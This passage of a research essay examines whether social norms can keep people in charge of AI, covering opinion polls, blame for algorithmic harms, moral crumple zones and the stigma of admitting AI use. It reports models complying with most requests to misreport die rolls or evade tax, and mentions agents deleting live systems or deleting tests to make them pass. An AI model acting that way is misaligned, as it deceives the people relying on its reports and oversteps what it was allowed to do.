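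Several companies have begun to test these limits. In August 2025 NPR (2025) reported on Cathy Tie's Manhattan Project, the first company to announce publicly that it wanted to work towards gene-edited babies. It shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, whose launch statement described it as "solely focused on research". The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of such ventures, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way round the federal prohibitions. Another start-up, Preventive, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

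Academic restraint has also come under strain. In 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using a more precise technique to edit embryos that it never meant for pregnancy. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities and that Columbia may have broken it. Egli disputed that the work opens a path to enhancement, because it showed that one way of delivering the editing tool was toxic to embryos. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reported that in October two bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for enforceable international rules.

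Neither Undark nor Scientific American mentions any edited children born since He Jiankui's three. The norm may have helped prevent more, but the technique is also immature, many countries forbid its use, and few couples need it. Most people at risk of passing on a serious disease can have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Undark describes a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples whom screening could not help. Screening is a much poorer substitute for editing when parents want a taller or cleverer child, and the biologist Max Berry told a Californian conference in 2025 that enhancement was the only real use for the technology. Demand for enhancement will probably put the most pressure on the norm.

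### Nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, and that a stigma against first use has grown into something like a taboo. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that one can test for a taboo by seeing how people respond when an act's costs and benefits change, because those who regard the act as taboo should not easily change their minds.

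Press, Sagan and Valentino ran that test on the American public in *Atomic Aversion*, using a survey experiment, and found only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Respondents judged nuclear strikes largely by their military usefulness, and support rose when nuclear weapons were more effective than conventional ones at destroying the target.

Foreign disapproval might still restrain a government whose own citizens would back a nuclear strike. According to Schwartz (2024), American planners expected this in 1950. Schwartz tested the idea by surveying people in the United States and India. Respondents read about a possible nuclear strike, for example in a war with Iran or against a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory, and Schwartz varied which country carried it out. Support was no lower when an ally or partner used the weapon than when the respondents' own government did. Schwartz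 reported in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% approved of a foreign strike. None of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

Further experiments, starting in 2019, used variations on an imagined war with Iran that resembles President Truman's dilemma in 1945. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) concludes from them that answers depend heavily on the context and the person, and warns against assuming that leaders would avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

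These results weaken the claim that the public holds a taboo against using nuclear weapons. They are less relevant to Tannenwald's argument about governments, because a stigma could still be strong among the diplomats, officers and presidents who make the decisions. Eighty years without nuclear war doesn't show whether governments hold a taboo, since fear of retaliation would produce the same record. International law offers little further evidence, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning the weapons.

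### Comparing the cases

The table compares the six norms on five conditions that might help a norm survive. The third row refers to the older norm that the campaign against jaywalking overturned.

| Norm | Visible violations | Identifiable victims | Cheap substitute | Suppliers | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not drive drunk | Sometimes; police can test | Yes | A designated driver | Many | Strong |
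| Do not smoke indoors | Yes | Staff and customers, though harm is slow | Stepping outside | Many bars, few tobacco firms | Strong |
| Drivers answer for harm in the street | Yes | Yes, many of them children | None that kept the car's speed | Many, but well organised | Judges for it, later city codes against |
| Do not film strangers with glasses | Less and less | Sometimes | Glasses without a camera | Few | Patchy |
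| Do not start a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Rarely, unless someone announces it | The child and any descendants | Screening, for most couples | Few, but growing | Strong in many countries |
| Do not use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Conventional weapons, for many targets | Nine states | Weak |

The old norm of the street did not survive, even though violations were visible and victims were identifiable. Parades carried floats that showed cars as demons, and parents dedicated monuments to dead children. But obeying the norm meant driving slowly, which took away the main reason to own a car. Drinkers and smokers could follow the new norms and keep most of what they enjoyed. The nuclear surveys fit this pattern too, since support for nuclear strikes grew as the conventional substitute got worse. Of the five conditions, a substitute that requires little sacrifice seems most likely to matter,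 although six cases are too few to separate its effect from those of the others.

Having only a few suppliers can help or hurt a norm. One institute's licences can keep a gene-editing tool out of many clinics, and one optician's decision can remove a product from 400 shops. But producers can also pool their money against a norm, as the motor industry did, and one willing scientist was enough to produce the first gene-edited children. Legal enforcement can come before or after social acceptance. France banned smoking before most smokers accepted the ban, while in Los Angeles ridicule of jaywalkers prepared the way for arrests.

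Judged by these conditions, the software team's rule looks fragile. An approval given without reading the code looks the same as a careful one, and people harmed by a bug may never trace it to a skipped review. Reading less thoroughly saves reviewers time but weakens the protection the rule is meant to provide. Few laws require anyone to read the code.

These six cases are also famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often norms succeed. Suppose reformers try to establish a hundred norms and ten take hold. If historians write about eight of the successes and nine of the ninety failures, their readers will see success almost half the time instead of a tenth of the time. This selection can also make a feature that the well-known successes share look like a cause of their success, because nobody has checked how many forgotten failures shared it.

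## What the public wants people to decide, and how far that binds anyone

Most Americans already say they want people to stay in charge of AI. Campaigners for this norm therefore have an easier start than the campaigners against drunk driving, which many Americans tolerated at the time. But Americans also use AI more every year, and it is much less clear that their opinions restrain the companies and public offices that deploy it.

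### What Americans would let AI decide

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults about eight healthcare tasks. For each task, respondents could accept AI doing it on its own, accept it with a final human review, or want no AI involved. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 26% would let AI translate for a patient on its own, 52% would want a human to review the translation, and 12% wanted no AI. Respondents were most opposed to AI making decisions on insurance claims. Only 5% would let it do so on its own, and 46% wanted no AI involved. On a separate question, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, twice the share who would be comfortable.

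People may still want a human involved when AI is more accurate. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with 1,397 adults in March. Asked to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% preferred to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. Those who chose both were not necessarily choosing worse care, because a weaker reader can still catch mistakes that a stronger one misses, and the question didn't specify whether the two together would be more accurate than the AI alone.

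People are just as wary outside medicine. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI not to be used at all. Rutgers used an online quota sample, which is weaker than Pew's randomly recruited panel, but the two surveys' results are broadly consistent.

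Majorities are largest on the vaguest questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, and 64% said AI was developing too quickly. However, "human control" could mean anything from a doctor approving a diagnosis to an off switch for a large model. Respondents could also rate several goals as important, including technological innovation, so they didn't have to say what they would give up for control. A CBS News poll from the same month, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

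### How opinion has moved since 2022

The best record of an earlier shift comes from Switzerland. Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it. They asked for "the optimal way" to make seven decisions, from spotting fake news to releasing prisoners. The table shows the average answers across all seven.

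| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human | 18% | 26% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| AI, with a human who always checks | 30% | 26% |
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |

Most people in both years wanted some mix of human and AI involvement, and letting AI decide while a human checks lost the most support. By 2023, about 40% wanted only humans involved in the gravest decisions, such as releasing a prisoner or ending a patient's therapy. Baumann and colleagues associate these changes with the boom in generative AI, but other events in those 17 months may also have contributed.

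Those answers are now more than three years old, and later American polls used different questions, so their results cannot extend the Swiss trend. Several show attitudes toward AI becoming less favourable. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which the share of people open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%.

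Other averages have barely moved, sometimes because groups moved in opposite directions. Pew found that Americans were about as divided in 2026 as in 2022 over whether AI would improve patients' health. But the share of adults under 30 who expected it to make health worse rose from 29% to 45%, while people over 65 became more hopeful. In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

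The party split matters because group loyalty can stop a norm from spreading, as it did when Ehret and colleagues put pictures of Trump and Biden on the options in their game. So far, the parties differ more in how much they trust AI than in what they want done about it. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

### Letting AI do the work and keeping the last word

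Parole and diagnosis are a small part of what people might delegate to AI agents. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about 45 uses of agents in nine areas of life. Each person considered one use from each area and said how much of the task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. In 15% of answers they wanted AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none. People were most willing to hand over emails, translation and other communication, where they wanted full automation in 25% of answers. For mental health and emotional support, they wanted full automation in 10% of answers and no AI in 32%.

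Participants who accepted some automation then described how the AI should do the task. One wanted an agent to find an appointment time but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement, oversight or final authority.

The evidence that people want final authority is thinner than that conclusion suggests. Of the 2,156 answers the researchers could classify, only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, choose, override or decide. Far more asked for help or collaboration (66%) or asked the AI to carry out the task itself (48%), and some answers did both. Many respondents may have taken their own approval for granted, since the question did not mention oversight. The researchers also recruited only people who had used AI, and 62% felt positive about it, so the respondents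 were friendlier to AI than the general public.

When Pew offered human review as an answer, half or more chose it for several tasks, but few of Wheeler's respondents brought it up themselves. The comparison is rough, since booking a flight is less serious than reading a scan. Still, it suggests that much of the public's support for oversight is agreement with an idea a pollster suggested, which may be weaker than an unprompted demand.

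People may also want less control as they become familiar with AI. Those who trusted the agent more, or who had already used AI for the same task, wanted it to do more. Wheeler and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they cannot tell whether trust leads people to delegate or whether some people are more inclined both to trust and to delegate.

Shao and colleagues (2025) examined 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary. A norm of keeping people in charge would be hardest to keep on those tasks, because an employer could save money by involving people only as much as the experts thought necessary. AI agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so there are probably more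 such tasks now, unless workers' wishes have changed too.

### Differences between cultures

People differ in how much they want to control AI. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents to imagine their ideal AI. The Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it. They were also more willing than European Americans to let it have autonomy, spontaneity and emotions. African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups.

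Ge and colleagues explain this through people's ideas of the self. European Americans tend to see themselves as separate individuals who act on a passive environment, so a machine that influences them doesn't fit that view. Chinese people more often see themselves as connected to surroundings that constantly influence them. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and it concerns an imagined future AI. Someone could want a warm, spontaneous AI companion and still insist that only a human judge should grant parole.

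Pew's survey offers a rough check of Ge and colleagues' account within the United States. In it, 65% of Asian adults were open to AI playing some role in insurance claims, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults. Pasquini (2026) reports in the survey's *Appendix* that 39% of Asian adults were comfortable with their doctor using AI, compared with 31% of White and 30% of Black adults. The Asian figures fit the account, but Black adults answered almost exactly as White adults did. Pew's Asian sample also represents only English speakers, and their roots are in many countries. Richer and better-educated people were more open to AI on all eight tasks, so income and schooling may account for part of the difference.

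Opinions can differ under the same national laws. In Switzerland, French speakers found AI less acceptable than German speakers did, and the gap for medical decisions grew between 2022 and 2023.

Larger comparisons are scarce. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, and only about a tenth compared several countries. Much of the research is about Americans. The United States was the subject of 28% of the publications, China of 8% and India of 6%.

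Biały and colleagues also found that attitudes depend on how much people trust the institution using the AI. This may help explain the hostility to AI in insurance. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), at least half of Americans had little or no confidence in how insurers, AI companies or the government would handle AI in healthcare, but only 25% felt that way about doctors. Patients who want a human to decide probably have a doctor in mind, and might be no happier with a decision by an insurance employee than with one by AI.

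### Why people use what they worry about

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of Americans had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Worry does not seem to stop people from using AI, since 48% of the daily users said they were worried about it. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that opinion of AI worsened.

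Pew Research Center (2026) found that half of the Americans who use chatbots ask them what is causing their symptoms. In the same month, most Americans told Pew they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI. These findings are less contradictory than they look, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer or see a doctor. A patient whose doctor relies on AI has much less control over what happens next, and may not know the doctor is using it.

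Some people also have little choice about using AI. Nearly a third of employed Americans told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires it. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". The last reason is a social expectation too, and it encourages delegation. Doctors may feel this expectation. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' use of AI surged this year and that many use it to make clinical decisions despite worries about its accuracy.

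### Why an attitude is not yet a norm

These polls record what people think AI should do, but a social norm also depends on what people expect of one another. To find out whether doctors have a norm of checking AI's work, a researcher would have to ask them how many of their colleagues check it and how many think doctors should. The researcher would then have to find out whether the doctors would keep checking if their colleagues stopped.

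Doctors' beliefs about what others expect may well be wrong. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than healthcare providers assumed. In Riyadh, men who learned what their neighbours thought felt freer to do something most of them already accepted. Doctors who learned what patients think might likewise delegate more to AI. They would still have a reason to check its work, because the same poll found that patients' comfort depends on human oversight.

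The public also has few ways to sanction anyone. Healthcare Dive reports that 53% of Americans think they have little or no influence on whether their doctors use AI, and almost half do not know whether it has already been used in their treatment. In the tipping-share model, an insurer might save 3 each time it lets AI decide a claim alone, and lose 10 each time a patient finds out and objects. If patients find out about one such decision in five, the insurer expects to lose only 2 per decision and has no reason to stop, even if every patient in the country would object. Disclosure would make violations easier to notice, and about three-quarters of Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers.

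### Whether opinion changes what companies and governments do

Health insurers have been moving AI into the area where Americans want it least. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports that insurers, which long used AI to process claims after treatment, now also use it in decisions about which patients to flag, which treatments to approve in advance and what care to recommend. This does not prove that insurers are defying the public, because humans may review many of these decisions and Pew asked only about claims. But AI's unpopularity has not stopped insurers from expanding its use. Many Americans get their insurance through an employer, so they cannot easily switch if they dislike how their insurer uses AI.

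Voters also have little leverage over governments on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 51% opposed the military's use of AI to select targets. But AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who chose a party split almost evenly. Since Democrats and Republicans also care about human control to a similar degree, a politician who neglects it has little reason to fear losing votes to the other party.

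Disapproval has had a clearer effect on Meta's smart glasses, which Hans Anders decided to stop selling. A shop can lose customers to its competitors, and bystanders can object to glasses they see in front of them. The prospect of regulation may have added to the pressure, though.

Polls about AI measure opinion before anyone has campaigned hard to change people's minds about a particular rule. Cincinnati's proposed speed limiter for cars seemed popular until the motor industry paid for a campaign against it.

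## Blame, stigma and disclosure when someone uses AI

Disapproval changes what people do only if it reaches someone who could have acted differently. A sharp comment works on a programmer who approved unread code, because they could have read it and can read the next change. The same comment would be wasted on the AI agent that wrote the code. It would be unfair to a reviewer who had two minutes to read a thousand lines, and it might never reach the manager who told everyone to "just get it shipped".

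### Anger at algorithms, and at the people behind them

People are often less angry about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about AeonTech, an imaginary software company that hired almost no women because its first round of screening gave women's applications fewer stars. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm did. Average outrage was 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

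The first 240 participants had shown no clear difference, so the researchers recruited more than 500 others. Five further studies, covering discrimination by race, age and gender, all found less outrage at algorithms. Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, report a similar gap in how much people want to punish. But in four studies with 1,252 people, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found that participants attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same act. Bigman also worked on the outrage studies, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't fully explain the conflict. How people picture the algorithm may matter. Sarial-Abi (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, found that members of legally protected groups reacted more negatively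 when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories the way humans do.

An algorithm cannot feel ashamed, so lower outrage at it would weaken a norm only if the company escaped blame too. The evidence for that is mixed. In another of Bigman and colleagues' studies, participants rated their outrage at AeonTech before and after learning about the discrimination. Beforehand, they were angrier at a company that screened applicants by algorithm (24 out of 100) than at one that used a specialist (11). Afterwards, the ratings were 65 and 60, too close to tell apart. When participants compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60).

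For *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person, but less responsible when an outside firm had developed the algorithm. An agency that wants to avoid blame might therefore gain more from buying its software from an outside firm than from automating its decisions.

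People blame humans for what machines do when they can see how humans contributed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that the unfairness and harmfulness of an AI system's decisions increased blame for its designers and users, with little or no effect on blame for the system itself. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the programmers of a discriminating algorithm worked for a company known for its hostility to women. Outrage rose to 5.83 on a seven-point scale, nearly the same as for a human culprit (5.85). When the programmers came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally, outrage was 4.96.

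An organisation's choice of algorithm can also attract blame. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which an organisation chose between an accurate algorithm with a gender bias and a fair one that made more mistakes. The choice provoked moral emotions in people it did not affect, and those emotions influenced whether they would speak well or badly of the organisation.

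The way people describe a failure can hide the human choices behind it. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) objects to explanations that stop at a system's "autonomous" behaviour. If an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, someone gave it permission to delete things, someone designed its training and someone approved its use. Colleagues will know whom to question if the report says that the operations manager gave an untested agent permission to delete the systems, rather than only that the agent deleted them.

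### The moral crumple zone

The responsibility gap leaves no one fairly answerable for a harm, but people may still find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation survives, according to notes for a session led by Elish from EPIC, a community of ethnographers who work in industry. The person may end up in this position by accident or because someone intended it.

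Memex's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* applies Elish's idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the backup driver of a self-driving Uber. The Uber case shows that the idea is useful but can be hard to apply.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Prosecutors said that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone, according to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide two and a half years after the crash, and Vasquez pleaded not guilty, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. In July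 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment under a plea agreement. The sentence was three years of supervised probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates such crashes, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. According to the board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Yet Uber faced no criminal charges, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case*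 (2023), which also quotes the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, as saying that safety must be a driver's first priority "regardless of whatever technology might be available".

The investigation found that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, so Vasquez had some power to prevent it. This makes the case a less clear example than that of a pilot whose instruments give false readings. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a road for hours while a machine did the driving, which predictably leads to lapses of attention. Punishing Vasquez might make other backup drivers more careful, but the criminal case put no pressure on Uber's managers, who could have put a second person in every car.

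Office workers can end up in a similar position. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* describes people who review the recommendations of AI hiring tools without seeing the reasoning behind them, in work their employer has arranged for speed. The records then list each approval as a human decision, without showing whether the reviewer had a practical alternative. On the software team, a manager could create a crumple zone by tripling the number of agents without hiring more reviewers. The rule and the name on each change would stay the same, but the reviewer would have a third of the time to read it.

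### Why delegators feel freer to cheat

People can also use a machine to obscure their own part in wrongdoing. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number they reported, whatever the die had shown, so they could earn more by lying.

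In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple computer program do it. The researchers varied how participants instructed the program. In the second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Honesty rates were similar in both studies.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
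|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell furthest when participants could get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. They could turn a dial towards profit and leave the method to the machine, whereas writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" plainly orders a false report. Köbis and colleagues argue that this vagueness weakens the moral deterrents to cheating, which include seeing oneself as dishonest and being seen that way by others. Honesty also fell when participants wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected,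 so handing over the task may reduce honesty a little even when the instructions are clear.

The dial probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. Participants counted as honest only if they set it all the way to accuracy, so a setting one notch short counted as partial cheating. But the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. The stakes were also small, at most 60 cents, and nobody else visibly lost anything.

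Most people instruct today's AI agents in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not clearly ask the model for more cheating than the human. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across this die-roll task and a similar one about tax evasion, even though refusing lost them money. The language models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

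The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much older than today's, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting the rolls. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked well only on GPT-4.

A human assistant who receives a dishonest request can refuse, and may also tell someone. A compliant machine does neither, so delegating to it leaves one fewer person who can enforce the norm. But the machine may leave better evidence, because a saved instruction to "hit the target whatever it takes" is harder to deny than a spoken request. MJ Rathbun's operator left such a record too, though anonymity made it less useful.

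Norms could therefore apply to instructions as well as results. A software team could disapprove of anyone who tells an agent to "make the tests pass" without telling it not to delete them. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim they didn't know what the machine would do, and always offering the option not to delegate. Many people might choose that option, since 74% of participants who had tried both delegating and doing the task themselves said they would rather do it themselves in future.

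### Whether people hold AI delegates to the same standard

An employer who sends a language model to negotiate might hope the other side will forgive a mean offer because a machine made it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested this with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, using two economic games. Participants rated how socially appropriate each possible action was, and earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. The bonus encourages people to report what they think others approve of instead of their own opinion, so the method measures something close to a normative expectation.

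In the Dictator Game, one player divides £10 and the other has to accept the result. One group of participants rated how appropriate each split was when a person chose it, while another group read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But the second group rated eight of the eleven possible splits lower than the first group did, including every split that favoured the person who delegated. The largest gap was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, for giving the other player £4.

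Even the equal split was rated 0.20 lower when a model made it. The recipient gets £5 either way, so the money can't explain the difference. Participants may have disapproved of handing such a decision to a machine at all, although the experiment did not test that separately.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player can reject the other's offer, and then neither gets anything. Participants thought it no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a language model than one from a person. But they found it more acceptable to reject an offer of £6 or more if it came from a model, perhaps because such an offer short-changed the person the model was acting for. When the model decided whether to accept an offer on someone's behalf, participants judged its rejections about the same as a human's.

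People therefore expected the same ideal behaviour from an AI delegate as from a person, and judged its divisions of money somewhat more harshly. This suggests that delegating to an AI may not help someone avoid blame, although the harsher judgement did not come with more support for punishing low offers. The participants were also rating imaginary behaviour in a single encounter. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an earlier experiment in which people playing repeated rounds were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a human.

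### The penalty for admitting to AI use

People also think less of colleagues who use AI even when nothing has gone wrong. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In one, people imagined using either an AI tool or a conventional software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell managers and colleagues about it.

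They had good reason to worry. In another of the experiments, participants read descriptions of employees and judged those who had help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who had other help or none. When participants acted as managers making a hiring decision, those who did not use AI themselves were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly.

In thirteen experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted professors, analysts, designers and even investment funds less if they disclosed using AI than if they said nothing about it. In one experiment, students' trust in a professor was 16% lower when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. The effect appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and however the researchers worded it. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that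 people see using AI as a departure from how someone in that role ought to work.

This disapproval does fall on people who had a choice, since they could have done the work themselves. But it penalizes the wrong people if the goal is to keep people in charge. A programmer who has an agent write a change, reads every line and says so openly will face disapproval, while a colleague who approves an agent's change unread and doesn't mention the agent will avoid it. LLVM's policy suits that goal better because it targets unread code rather than the use of AI.

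### How stigma hides the work that needs checking

A penalty for admitting to AI use gives people a reason to hide it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Among employees, 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own, and 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Both figures are self-reported, and people who hide their AI use from colleagues may also be reluctant to admit it in a survey, so the true shares could be higher.

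Fear of stigma is a plausible reason for this secrecy, but not the only one. Some employees may be breaking a company rule, or may worry that their employer will give them more work if it learns how quickly they can finish. In *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) reported that 69% of the professionals its AI system interviewed mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. That figure supports a link between stigma and secrecy, but it comes from a company that sells AI, and the professionals who mentioned stigma did not necessarily hide their AI use because of it.

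A worker's choice between admitting and hiding AI use resembles the choice in the tipping-share model. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party damages trust more than disclosure does, so suppose that a worker loses 2 points of respect by admitting to AI use and 4 by being found out. Hiding is then the better choice unless the chance of discovery is above one in two. If colleagues became more tolerant and the worker lost only 1 point by admitting it, hiding would be the worse choice once the chance of discovery rose above one in four.

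When people hide their use of AI, skipped reviews become harder to notice. A teammate who knows that an agent wrote a change can ask whether anyone has read it, but if the change seems to be a colleague's own work, the teammate has no reason to ask. In the tipping-share model, if the chance of noticing a skipped review falls far enough, the reading norm ends even if everyone follows it at first.

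Secrecy can also mislead people about what their colleagues do. On a team of 20 programmers, for example, 16 might secretly use agents. Twelve of them read every change and four don't, and two of those four are found out when they cause bugs. The only two known users are careless, although three-quarters of all the users are careful. A newcomer who judges by the known cases will conclude that nobody who uses an agent reads its code, and may see little point in reading it either.

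Secrecy is also a problem for researchers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish asking an AI for information from adopting its answer in an important decision with little checking. They conclude that we don't yet know how common such adoption is, because most studies record what people intend to do or say they do, and few observe their behavior directly.

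The same incentives discourage people from following disclosure rules. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to disclose AI use with an "Assisted-by" tag, which may make reviewers think less of them. Some contributors who leave the tag out probably forget it or have never heard of it, so stigma may not be the reason. But contributors would have more reason to use the tag if they got something in return, such as a reviewer who knows which kinds of mistake to look for.

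### Whether the penalty will fade

Stigma may decline as more people use AI. Few accountants, for example, would now hide their use of spreadsheets from clients. Reif and colleagues found signs of this in their hiring experiment, where participants who often used AI preferred candidates who used it too. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure still reduced trust among people with favourable attitudes to technology, but by less.

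These results compare different people at one time, so they do not show that a sceptical manager becomes more tolerant after a year of using AI. People who already liked AI may have taken it up sooner. In Quinnipiac's polls, Americans' opinion of AI worsened in the same year that they used it more, which is another reason for doubt. Colleagues could also stop minding AI for routine emails but still disapprove of it for grading or medical advice.

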